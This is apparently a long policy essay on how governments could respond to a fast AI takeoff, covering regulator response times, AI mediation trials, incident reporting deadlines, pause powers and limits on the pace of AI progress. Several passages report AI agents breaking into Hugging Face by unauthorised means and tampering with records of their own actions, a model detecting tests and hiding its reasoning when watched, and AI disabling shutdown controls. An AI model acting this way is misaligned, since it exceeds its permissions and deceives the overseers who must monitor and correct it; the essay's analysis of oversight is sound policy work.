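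Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, gives examples for the US government. Its standards institute could test new AI systems soon after they appear, officials could monitor compliance with export controls automatically, and legislators could quickly check whether a bill conflicts with existing law. Forethought also suggests a new kind of diplomacy for cases where rivals fail to reach a deal because negotiating it would reveal their secrets. Their AI delegates could share the secrets, report only the agreed terms and forget everything else, though each side would need a way to check that the other's delegate had forgotten.

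### A century of events in a decade

In Forethought's study, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse imagine a century of events squeezed into the decade after 1925 to explain why such tools may not be enough. In this scenario, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty newly independent countries write their constitutions within a year, and governments set up the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union in less than eight months. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

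If people also thought, learned and argued ten times as fast, nothing important would change, because the same events would happen sooner. The danger comes from whatever doesn't speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that anyone can speed up human thought and conversation much. People also learn to run institutions by trial and error, often over a lifetime, and a compressed decade would leave little time to see how one attempt turned out before making the next.

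Rules impose other delays. In November 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech announced the results of the final trial of their COVID-19 vaccine. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) met to discuss the vaccine almost a month later. Forethought suggests that one reason for the delay may have been a requirement to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Using AI to analyze the trial data faster would not have shortened that notice period.

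AI that can disrupt public debate may also arrive before AI that can help to govern it. A group that seized power using moderately capable AI would probably control the more capable systems that came later, so nobody else could use them to undo the damage. Forethought therefore advises leaving some problems, such as the search for new drugs, to future AI and starting early on those that involve treaties, training or the choice of leaders. Politicians' terms last years, and a bad leader might not follow even superintelligent advice.

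### How much of a response can tools shorten?

Suppose a regulator needs 90 days to go from the first report of a danger to an order that deals with it. Collecting evidence, analysing it and drafting the order take 60 days. The other 30 are fixed because the law gives the public time to comment, and senior people have to read the proposal, meet and agree.

If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, that part takes six days and the whole response takes 36. Even if the first part took no time, the response would still take 30 days. If AI progress is also ten times as fast as today, those 36 days contain 360 days of progress at today's rate. So although the regulator responds two and a half times as fast as before, it falls four times as far behind during each response.

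The same limit applies to AI research when people have to do some of the tasks. Working backwards from it shows how fast AI progress could get before tools were no longer enough. In the table, the regulator counts as keeping up if AI advances no further during its response than it would in 90 days at today's pace.

| Pace of AI progress, relative to today | Time allowed for the response | Speed-up needed in the 60 days of analysis and drafting |
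|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 45 days | 4 times |
| 2.5 times | 36 days | 10 times |
| 3 times | 30 days | Unlimited |
| 10 times | 9 days | Impossible unless the fixed part also shrinks |

Tools alone would fail as the pace approached three times today's, which is a much smaller acceleration than any intelligence explosion. Shortening the fixed part helps more. If that part took three days instead of 30, and AI still made everything else ten times as fast, the response would take nine days, just enough at a tenfold pace. These numbers are invented, but the fastest pace any response can match is its total time divided by the time that nobody can shorten. A regulator should therefore find out which of its own steps can't be sped up before buying software for the rest.

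Keeping up in this sense is also a modest goal, because a regulator that already responds too slowly would still be as far behind as it is now.

### Can AI help people agree faster?

Reaching agreement looks like one of the fixed steps, and it can be very slow. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how the United States took 20 years to change its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates went through many rounds of consultation, and both medical staff and patient groups praised the result.

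The best-known experiment on speeding up agreement comes from Google DeepMind. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI mediator on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. The mediator is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people who debate freely and rationally would come to agree.

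Participants considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, usually in groups of five whose members never spoke to one another. Each participant wrote a paragraph giving an opinion. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, a second predicted how each participant would rank them, and a vote-counting rule picked the winner from the predicted rankings. Participants rated and ranked a few of the best statements, criticised the top-ranked one, and then ranked a set of revised versions. Each question took about 15 minutes.

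Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with people by forming 75 groups of six and making one member of each the mediator, with a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about a fifth longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced negotiator.

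Group members also came to agree more. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question. This gap grew by about eight percentage points on average, roughly as if four people in every hundred had moved from the minority to the majority. Agreement did not change in separate groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. Mediation therefore seems to have caused the increase, but the mediator may not have to be an AI, because members converged in a similar way when their group preferred the human mediator's statement.

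A final test used 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Agreement rose again, and on five of the nine questions there was some evidence that different groups had moved in the same direction, but views on Brexit did not change. The sessions left out the expert testimony and fact-finding of a real citizens' assembly, and the machine can't check facts.

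The machine shortens response times less than it first appears to. It wrote a statement in seconds, while a human mediator took several minutes, but people spent most of the 15 minutes reading, writing and ranking, so even an instant machine would save almost nothing more. The larger gain would come from bigger groups, because hundreds of people could write their opinions at the same time and a newer model could read them all, though the experiment did not include groups that large. Participants also had nothing to lose by agreeing, whereas a company facing a costly order, or a state asked to give up a lead, may prefer slow talks.

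Using AI tools could also weaken legitimacy. The essay on AI mediation warns that a model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. Their votes would in effect count for less, and they would be unable to see why.

### Trials in government work

Governments have begun to test AI on work that delays decisions. When a British council plans where to allow new housing, officials have to read and group everything that residents and developers send in. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), from the UK housing ministry (MHCLG), describes a tool that cut this work from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes in its first trial. Officials still had to judge what the responses meant for the plan.

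A tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in two hours, at a cost of £240. According to Public Sector Executive, experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Checking took 92% of the total time, so a tool ten times as fast would have cut the total only from 24 hours to a little over 22.

The checking would matter less if the tool were reliable. Public Sector Executive also reports that Consult matched the experts' sorting 83% of the time, while the experts matched one another only 55% of the time. The official evaluation shows a much smaller advantage. It used a combined score from 0 to 1 for how many of the right themes a reader found and how many of the reader's chosen themes were right. The tool scored 0.79 and 0.82, and human reviewers scored 0.74 against one another, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves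 taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. TechRadar's *Humphrey to the rescue* notes that sorting opinions into themes is subjective and that the tool had no independent benchmark scores.

DSIT's *Government-built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, an announcement from the UK technology department, says officials will save more time by no longer reviewing every individual response, though they will always review the themes. This probably loses little for most responses. But if one engineer among 50,000 respondents notices that a proposal would not work, officials could miss the warning because the tool filed the letter with hundreds of ordinary complaints, even if the tool's average score is high.

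General-purpose assistants have saved much less time:

| Trial in UK government | Staff | Time saved per day | Share of a 7.5-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, across government, late 2024 | 20,000 | 26 minutes | 6% |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, work and pensions department, 2024–2025 | 3,549 | 19 minutes | 4% |
| Coding assistants, 50 departments and agencies | More than 1,000 | 56 minutes | 12% |

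The first trial, the UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), ran for three months, and staff reported the time savings themselves (Computing, *Civil servants save two weeks a year with AI, report*). The second figure comes from Markson (2026), *Copilot trial*, and the third from Markson (2025), *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) at least surveyed 2,535 people without Copilot for comparison. But it did not assign licences at random or measure anyone's work beforehand, as Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* notes. People who wanted the tool may have been more likely both to get it and to praise it. A trial of 1,000 staff at the Department for Business and Trade also found that most users saved time, but found no evidence that they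 became more productive, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025). Some tasks, such as scheduling, took longer than before.

A 6% saving would cut the hypothetical 90-day response to about 86.5 days. These trials tested assistants from 2024 and early 2025, and today's AI agents can carry out much longer tasks, so the figures are a poor guide to what government could now achieve. Tools that took over a whole step, as Consult did, performed best, while the assistants mostly helped individuals with parts of their existing work.

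### Why governments adopt AI slowly

Officials can only use the AI tools they are allowed to have, and in 2025 Vaintrob found that the US federal government was falling behind private companies in adopting AI. Private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and public-sector workers reported using it less than most Americans did. The Defense Department held between 70% and 90% of federal AI contracts. Civilian agencies were catching up from a low base, and the number of AI uses they disclosed more than doubled between 2023 and 2024.

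Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) drew on agencies' own lists of AI uses, jobs data and interviews, and concluded in April that federal adoption had accelerated. Most of the use was still in a handful of large agencies. This matters because a small agency may be the one that has to respond to a particular danger.

Vaintrob blames governments' slow adoption of AI on scarce technical staff, old computer systems, scattered data, complicated purchasing rules and weak incentives. An official who tries a new tool may be punished if it fails but gains little if it saves money. Forethought pointed out in 2025 that, for security reasons, civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best models available to the public.

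A constant delay in adopting AI tools also does more harm as AI progress speeds up, because an agency falls further behind the companies it regulates. Suppose the agency always uses tools that are a year old. If AI capability doubles every year, its tools are half as capable as the best available. If capability doubles every four months, they are one-eighth as capable, and if it doubles every month, the difference is more than 4,000-fold.

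Adopting too little AI now may lead a government to adopt too much later. Vaintrob expects that in a crisis agencies would buy powerful systems quickly, with less time to test them and fewer staff who understood them. She recommends teams of outside experts who could join the government at short notice, and tools they could bring. A comment under the forum version of *The AI Adoption Gap* objects that those tools would still require the same approvals, purchasing procedures and staff training. The objection is a good one, and it suggests that agencies should approve tools and train staff to use them before a crisis, even if the tools may never be used.

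### Quicker procedures and what they cost

People who want more agile institutions usually propose four changes: standing teams of experts, powers that a legislature delegates in advance, provisional rules that expire, and faster hiring and purchasing. All four shorten the fixed part of an institution's response time, which AI tools do not affect.

A standing team saves the time it takes to find people, get them security clearances and give them access to data. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at nuclear plants, and Chan and colleagues mention it as a possible model for AI companies. A permanent team could have started METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic with its interviews arranged and its data collected. But inspectors who spend years among a company's staff, and may want to work there one day, could come to see things as the company does.

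Delegated powers let an agency change details without a new law. The EU AI Act, for example, allows the European Commission to alter the amount of training compute above which the law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object. This is much faster than amending the Act, but if AI progressed at ten times today's pace, those three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now. The waiting period also keeps elected politicians in charge of the rule, so shortening it would weaken their control.

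The 2020 decisions on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine show both the benefit and the drawback of quicker procedures. Britain's medicines regulator examined the data in batches as they arrived, then used an existing power to authorise the vaccine temporarily on 2 December, nine days before the FDA. The American procedure was slower partly because outside experts questioned the evidence at a public meeting. Such a meeting may justify a delay of several days when many people distrust a new vaccine, but a nine-day delay would do much more harm if the danger were doubling every day.

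The FDA moved quickly on COVID-19 antibody tests. On 16 March 2020 it let manufacturers sell them without prior authorisation, provided they had checked the tests' accuracy themselves and notified the agency. Tests reached the market within weeks, but many performed badly. If 50 of every 1,000 people tested have had the disease and a test wrongly identifies a tenth of the rest as positive, it produces 95 false positives and at most 50 true ones, so most positive results are wrong. On 4 May the FDA tightened the policy, requiring commercial manufacturers to apply for authorisation and meet accuracy standards.

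The agency introduced a rule, found that it was wrong and changed it within seven weeks, which is fast for a regulator. A rule that took a year to write might have come too late to be useful. But the correction depended on bad tests being easy to compare with good ones, and on people being able to survive the mistake. If a provisional rule let a company deploy a dangerous AI system, there might be no chance to correct it.

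Expiry dates make such corrections more likely, because officials have to review a rule or let it lapse. Each rule's term also has to be short enough to keep up with the pace of change. At ten times today's pace, a six-month rule would have to cover five years' worth of progress. But if rules lasted only a few weeks, officials would spend much of their time renewing them, and a company that disliked one could wait for it to expire.

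Hiring and purchasing look like the easiest places to save time without giving up much. Vaintrob suggests standard contracts, faster security clearance and a system that lets one agency rely on another's approval of a product. Forethought adds that formal hiring procedures often reject skilled applicants who lack the right qualifications, and that government pay is too low to attract many others. The main danger here is capture by suppliers, because a few companies make the most capable AI systems and a government that depends on them for its daily work may hesitate to discipline them. The Australian Government's *Evaluation findings* reports that staff in a government trial raised a similar worry about being locked in to one supplier. Vaintrob proposes separating the officials who buy AI from those who regulate it, which would reduce the conflict of interest but wouldn't create more suppliers.

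### Handing decisions to AI

Speeding up procedures also has a limit, because eventually the slowest step is a person reading, thinking and deciding. The table shows how fast a 90-day response would have to become to keep up with the earlier takeoffs in which AI software improves a thousandfold.

| Length of takeoff | Pace of progress, relative to today | Time allowed for a 90-day response |
|---|---|---|
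| 6 months | 7.5 times | 12 days |
| 3 weeks | 65 times | 33 hours |
| 10 hours | 3,300 times | 39 minutes |

Twelve days is feasible for an agency with good tools, a standing team and the necessary powers. Thirty-three hours is close to what officials managed when they closed Silicon Valley Bank, but they knew what a bank run was and had a procedure for ending one. In 39 minutes, people could at best choose between options that somebody else had prepared, and keeping pace on anything more complicated would mean letting AI decide.

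Supporters of delegation can argue that refusing it would not keep people in control. If events move too fast for anyone to follow, the outcome depends on whoever or whatever acts in time, so an official who insists on deciding personally has no influence on it. AI might also make better decisions. Forethought expects future systems to forecast more accurately than the best human forecasters and to anticipate more of a policy's effects. A government could test such a system on thousands of past or simulated cases before relying on it, which it can't do with a new minister.

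Those tests would be most convincing for decisions that resemble earlier ones, but an AI takeoff would have no precedent. A capable system might also behave well in tests and differently afterwards. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a legitimate task and pursued it in unauthorised ways. If the systems that oversee AI companies are built on the models those companies are improving, both may share a flaw that neither would be likely to report.

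Automated systems can also interact badly even when each works as designed, as trading programs did in May 2010. Vaintrob mentions a similar danger from military systems that escalate a conflict. Two governments might each delegate decisions to such systems to keep up with the other, leaving nobody on either side time to check whether the threat was real.

Another objection applies even to AI that does exactly what it is told. Officials and soldiers sometimes refuse an unlawful order, or carry it out so slowly that a court or a newspaper has time to notice. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces them, nobody will be left to do this. The companies that supply the systems may be unable to help, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Human slowness protects people in this case, so a reform that eliminated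 every delay would also eliminate that protection.

Chan and colleagues suggest building some of that protection into the technology. Governments could require their AI systems to follow the law and publish the instructions that govern the systems' behaviour. Legislatures and citizens could have their own AI tools to detect and challenge abuses. These measures would help most in a takeoff that lasted months. If it lasted hours, a court working at human speed would rule long after it was over. AI judges could rule faster, but using them would also hand over people's last check on delegation to AI.

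A common compromise is to let AI act alone when people can easily reverse the result, as with pausing a training run for an hour, and to require human approval for everything else, such as launching a weapon. This boundary is hard to maintain because a long series of small, reversible steps can lead to an irreversible position, especially if nobody has time to review the series as a whole. Approval can also become a formality. An official who has to approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has 29 seconds for each, and will mostly agree with whatever the system recommends. In the Australian trial, some staff already worried that relying on an assistant would leave them without deep knowledge of their subjects, which they would need to disagree with its recommendations.

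How much to delegate therefore depends on the pace. At two or three times today's pace, governments can keep people in charge of every important decision and still respond in time, if they adopt the tools and remove unnecessary delays. At ten times, they could probably do this only for the most important decisions. A government that wanted AI to act for it in a ten-hour takeoff would have to give it that authority beforehand, based on how weaker systems had behaved.

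## Measures that must be in place before a fast takeoff

A government that wants AI to act for it in a ten-hour takeoff has to decide beforehand what would count as an alarm and how far the response may go, as in Bostrom's example of the nuclear suitcase. The other strategy, keeping AI from improving faster than people can follow, needs much of the same preparation, because a limit on the pace of improvement is useless unless somebody can measure that pace and stop whoever exceeds the limit.

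### Which signs should raise the alarm

A takeoff would show first inside AI companies, which use their best systems for their own research before selling them. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either don't properly cover this internal use or don't specify which figures companies must report. They suggest that companies report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI workers, so that outsiders could estimate the returns to research effort. Companies would report the share of research contributions that AI makes and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient, which could show that a takeoff had begun. They would also describe who decides to give research AI a wider role and how people supervise it.

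The figures also have to arrive often enough. A regulator that receives quarterly reports would get one about halfway through a six-month takeoff, but a three-week takeoff could start and finish between reports. To catch the shorter one, a computer would have to receive the figures at least daily and compare them with a threshold without waiting for a person.

There is no agreed threshold at which an AI model calls for extra caution. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set their own, but they share no common benchmark, according to *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times, 2026). Companies can also change their own rules. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) notes that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. A company could therefore loosen its threshold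 during a race, when it matters most.

The tests are also becoming less reliable. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could recognise a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it someone was reading. The testers said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. Electricity use and the length of a training cycle are harder for a model to fake, but they indicate how much work a laboratory is doing, not how capable its systems are.

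Any automatic alarm will sometimes go off by mistake. If a computer checks one indicator every day at each of five companies, and 1% of the checks give a false alarm, there will be about 18 false alarms a year. If a real takeoff came once in a decade, about 180 false alarms would come before it, and staff would probably have stopped taking the alarm seriously.

Requiring two independent indicators to agree would cut the false alarms to one every five or six years. But if each indicator catches 90% of real takeoffs, the pair catches only 81%. The indicators would also seldom be fully independent, because one large training run can move both. A better approach is to keep the first response short. Eighteen two-week pauses a year would take up about 14% of the five companies' research time, but if each pause lasted an hour, they would lose almost none.

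### How quickly companies have to report

Deadlines for reporting AI incidents already exist. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU has a code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The last two columns show how much capability would grow before each deadline in a takeoff where it rose a thousandfold over six months, and in one where it doubled every day.

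| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline | Growth in a six-month takeoff | Growth with daily doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 4% | 2 times |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | 78% | 33,000 times |
| RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | 12% | 8 times |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 8% | 4 times |
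| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days | 21% | 32 times |
| EU code | Death | 10 days | 47% | 1,000 times |
| EU code | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 78% | 33,000 times |

All of these deadlines would work in a six-month takeoff, though 15 days is uncomfortably long. If capability doubled daily, even the 24-hour report would describe a system half as capable as the one running when the report was filed.

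The deadlines also don't cover the time before a company notices an incident. OpenAI may have taken 54 days to discover the Medicare breach, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that. Even a quick report can sit unread, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did for almost 36 hours.

These rules have a more basic gap, which is that they cover incidents, and a takeoff might not begin with one. SB 53 requires reports of events such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls. A company whose research became ten times as fast without an accident would have no incident to report. Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but by default only every three months.

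### The power to pause a workload

Chan and colleagues want governments to work out emergency procedures with AI companies and data-centre operators, including ways to pause specific AI research workloads. Pausing only those workloads is easier than a general shutdown, because hospitals and businesses could keep their existing AI services. Rodriguez notes that companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow while people kept using ChatGPT.

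Automated research is difficult to tell apart from other AI workloads. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a forum post, suggests hardware that can detect whether a chip is training a model or running one. Such hardware could reveal a large training run, but it wouldn't identify automated researchers, because an AI agent that writes code and plans experiments is a finished model in use, just like a chatbot. A government would therefore need companies to register in advance which computers and accounts they use for automated research.

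The law would also have to set how long a pause lasts. For example, an automatic alarm could stop registered workloads for an hour, a named official could extend the pause to three days, and a separate body could approve anything longer. Three days is enough to rule out a faulty reading but probably not to explain a real alarm, given that METR needed eleven weeks to assess Anthropic.

Someone would then have to decide whether to continue the pause without understanding what had happened, so the default matters. A pause that ends unless officials renew it protects the company from an open-ended order, but a dangerous system may restart before anyone knows why the alarm went off. If the pause instead continues until the company shows that its system is safe, a false alarm could stop its research for months.

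Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. A government could also exempt its own military projects. Lawmakers could reduce both dangers by setting one numerical trigger for everyone and requiring officials to publish each order. They could also require several authorities to agree, as the 1991 banking law does. But gathering those authorities took a weekend in March 2023, so joint approval is better suited to extending an order for a long period than to issuing one in the first hour.

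Regulators' existing powers are poorly suited to a fast takeoff. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model's sale or order its recall. Neither measure necessarily stops a company from using the model for its own research, which is where a takeoff would happen.

A shutdown control also has to work when someone uses it. When OpenAI shut down a family of models in July 2026, it missed one version. In a public lecture in November, Christiano explained why shutting down a hostile AI would be harder than it sounds. A shutdown control is easiest for an AI to disable when both run on the same network. Chan and colleagues suggest keeping some research systems on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. This would also limit what an AI could do before anyone shut it down.

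### Hotlines and rehearsals

In 1962, Washington took almost twelve hours to receive and decode Nikita Khrushchev's first offer to settle the Cuban missile crisis. The American and Soviet governments set up a hotline the following year. The Korea Times argues that the United States and China need similar channels for AI, and that these "should not be improvised." It cites the two countries' November 2024 agreement not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, and suggests extending existing economic talks to cover loss of control of AI and recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios.

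A hotline would let one government tell another that an AI system nobody was directing had attacked its networks. The other government might not believe it, because a call alone would not prove it. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend routinely sharing incident reports and warning signs, which would give each side some basis for judging the other's claims in an emergency. A hotline would be most useful in a takeoff of weeks or months, when a frightened rival might consider striking first. In a ten-hour takeoff, the leaders might have nothing to tell each other until it was over.

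Governments can practise responding to a fast takeoff. Chan and colleagues recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion, and point to three existing exercises: Intelligence Rising, the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, and a "cyber surprise" scenario that RAND wrote up in March 2026.

In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies that compete to develop advanced AI. Its facilitators reviewed 43 games in 2024 and reported that races between the teams were destabilising. Players reached international agreements but often struggled to make them last, and sudden crises could change the course of a game. The review relied on the facilitators' observations and did not include a controlled comparison of groups with more and less time. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, with participants playing the main actors in a takeoff,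 including the AI systems. Because these exercises informed the scenario, they are not independent evidence for it.

Games that simulate an AI takeoff compress years of events into an afternoon, which lets players feel the pressure. But the designers choose how fast AI improves and the facilitators tell players what has happened, so players skip much of the noticing and understanding that took longest in real incidents. Players also expect a crisis, which real officials usually don't. A drill could test directly how long officials take to notice and understand a problem. For example, an unannounced test message to Services Australia's tip-off address would have revealed the 36-hour delay at almost no cost.

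### A limit on how fast AI may improve

Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period. To set such a limit, a government could start from its own response time. Suppose it needs *T* days to respond and will accept capability growing by a factor of *g* while it does so. The shortest doubling time it can allow is

*D* = *T* × ln 2 / ln *g*

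If it accepts growth of 50%, then *g* is 1.5 and *D* is about 1.7 times its response time.

| Response time | Shortest doubling time allowed | Shortest time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 154 days | 4.2 years |
| 12 days | 21 days | 7 months |
| 3 days | 5 days | 7 weeks |

The first row is already stricter than current practice, because software improvements alone have been doubling training efficiency about every 4.5 months. A government that acted faster could safely allow faster progress, so quicker procedures would directly benefit the companies.

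*An AI slowdown is better than a pause* proposes a much tighter limit, under which the progress made in 2025 would take five to ten years. A 90-day response would then span only 9 to 18 days of progress at the 2025 pace. The slowdown would start as soon as possible and last until superintelligence arrived, so according to the post, nobody would have to choose the right moment to begin or end it. In a forum discussion, Davidson also leans towards a slowdown over a pause with the same total delay, because researchers could work on new safety problems as they appeared.

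Any of these limits would be hard to enforce. A regulator with figures as uncertain as METR's for Anthropic could catch a company going ten times too fast, but not one going 20% too fast. A single training run could also exceed the limit before the developer knew it. Regulators could instead limit computing power, which is easier to measure, but that wouldn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms.

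### Who would slow down first

On 12 September 2026, Amodei urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up, ETV Bharat reports. He called in his essay for independent evaluators inside the leading companies, then industry coordination on the pace of progress, and finally international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. Without evaluators, no company could check that a rival was keeping to an agreed pace, although having them does not itself slow development.

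Supporters of a slowdown also circulated an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi accepts that a collective choice about AI's direction would give some group of people a mechanism for controlling it, which is a reason for worry. He replies that people should work out the best way to make that choice, because otherwise they may not keep control at all. He also observes that the letter's opponents want AI to go fast, but that the future they describe is "not all that fast" compared with an intelligence explosion. The two sides therefore disagree partly about a forecast, since someone who expects decades of steady growth has little reason to accept a slowdown.

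Others suspect the companies' motives. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions the theory that AI leaders want to slow frontier AI development because they have spent enormous sums on a race that none of them can win. Such a motive wouldn't make a slowdown a bad idea, but it would be a reason to let outsiders set the terms, since companies that agree among themselves to slow down might also be protecting themselves against newcomers.

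Rivals who refuse to slow down are the larger problem. Rodriguez writes that a company that holds back for a week may lose customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first, even if all would prefer a slower race. The same is true of countries. *We're Not Ready*, an older essay, warns that campaigning for a pause could produce a partial one, where some countries impose restrictions and researchers move to others.

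An agreement to slow AI development may need only a few participants. The Korea Times puts about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States and 15% in China, so an agreement between the two could cover about 90% of it. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed that fewer than ten people, mainly company heads and a few national leaders, could probably bring about a slowdown if they agreed. He added that none of the company heads wanted to act alone. Talks are easier in a small group, but the participants still need a reason to trust the result, so Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways of verifying such agreements before they need them.

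### Christiano's case for slowing early

Christiano, who defined a slow takeoff in 2018, argues in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that AI companies should slow down before an intelligence explosion because slowing down during one would be much harder. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself.

Christiano gives roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and he thinks people would probably lose control during a rapid takeoff. A company that saw this coming would want to stop and study its system, but he doubts that today's companies could keep such a valuable system, or the methods for building it, from being leaked or stolen. A theft would give the company a rival with the same system and perhaps less caution, so it could no longer safely wait. He also thinks companies and governments lack procedures mature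 enough to detect problems in time. He therefore wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

Christiano says in his first lecture that no quantitative model or record of similar cases supports any particular probability of an AI takeover. His case for preparing early doesn't depend on a precise probability. If a company needs a year to secure its models and a takeoff lasts six months, security work that begins with the takeoff will finish six months after it ends. The same calculation applies to alarms, emergency laws and verification.

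Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses the term *capability restraint* for the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. He finds a strong case for "building the brakes", meaning giving people the option to slow down if stronger evidence shows that they must. He thinks the hard questions are whether particular forms of restraint would be feasible and desirable in practice.

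Putting these measures in place doesn't by itself require anyone to stop developing AI now. A company could improve its security while it continued development, and if the work took a year and a takeoff was five years away, a pause would add little. Paul Christiano wants a pause because he thinks the takeoff may come before the measures are ready. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, agrees that theft of models is a danger. He doubts that a company could protect a model running in commercial data centres around the world from a determined state, though it would have a better chance with a model used only internally. But he thinks people worry far too much that rivals would catch up through their own work during a pause.

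Davidson shares Bostrom's worry that a pointless pause could make people refuse the next one, though he accepts that it might also make them more willing to pause again. He thinks a pause shortly after GPT-4's release in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing useful. Christiano's proposal partly meets this objection because it gives the pause a definite task. Outsiders could test whether a company had become harder to break into, but they would find it much harder to judge whether it had made enough general progress on safety.

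### If an explosion is coming anyway

The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, objects that slowing AI development can't solve the problem. If AI can start an intelligence explosion at some level of capability, developers will reach that level. Halving the pace might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and Smith doesn't believe governments could achieve one. He expects safety research to fall behind as soon as the explosion starts, after which superintelligent AI would choose its own values.

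Smith is right that a delay has no value unless people use it. But two years is long enough to secure a company's models, pass an emergency law or install an automatic safeguard, and five years is nearly enough for a law on the scale of the AI Act. His estimate concerns when the explosion would begin, but a speed limit could also affect how long it lasts. If the limit still applied after the threshold and halved the pace, a six-month takeoff would take a year, though a ten-hour takeoff would take only 20 hours, which would hardly help.

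His objection is therefore strongest against a temporary slowdown that ends before the dangerous period, after which progress could partly catch up. Bostrom and a comment in the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire* both raise this danger. To avoid it, governments would have to lift the limit gradually or keep it in place until they could respond to faster progress.

Smith also doubts that an explosion would be much more dangerous than the fast, steady progress already under way, which he expects to make AI superhuman in most fields within a few years. That is a reason to prepare for rapid progress in general rather than concentrate on explosions. Secure models, incident reports and tested shutdown procedures would be useful in either case.

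### What a delay would cost

If superintelligence would cure most diseases, each month of delay means deaths it could have prevented. About five million people die each month. Even if superintelligence prevented every death from the day it arrived, a one-month delay would save more living people than it lost, provided it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. A one-year delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.7 points. People who put the risk at 10% or more would consider these reductions small, but a delay that achieved nothing would lose lives whatever the level of risk.

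Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, draws the same conclusion more bluntly, calling the stakes of too much regulation "minuscule" beside those of too little. She also thinks that if people stopped developing AI, they would be unlikely to abandon it for very long. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, disagrees about how long a pause would last, arguing that heavy investment drives much of today's progress and that a pause might frighten investors away, leaving only the slower improvement of computer chips. wolajacy thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

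Investors might well leave, as they did in the "AI winters" of the 1970s and late 1980s. But both times the money eventually returned, even though AI was far less useful then than it is now. This history suggests that a delay of years is more plausible than a permanent end. A speed limit would also frighten investors less than a halt, because companies could keep selling today's models and developing better ones.

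### What governments and companies had adopted by December 2026

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting | In force in California and for companies that signed the EU code. New York's law starts on 1 January 2027 |
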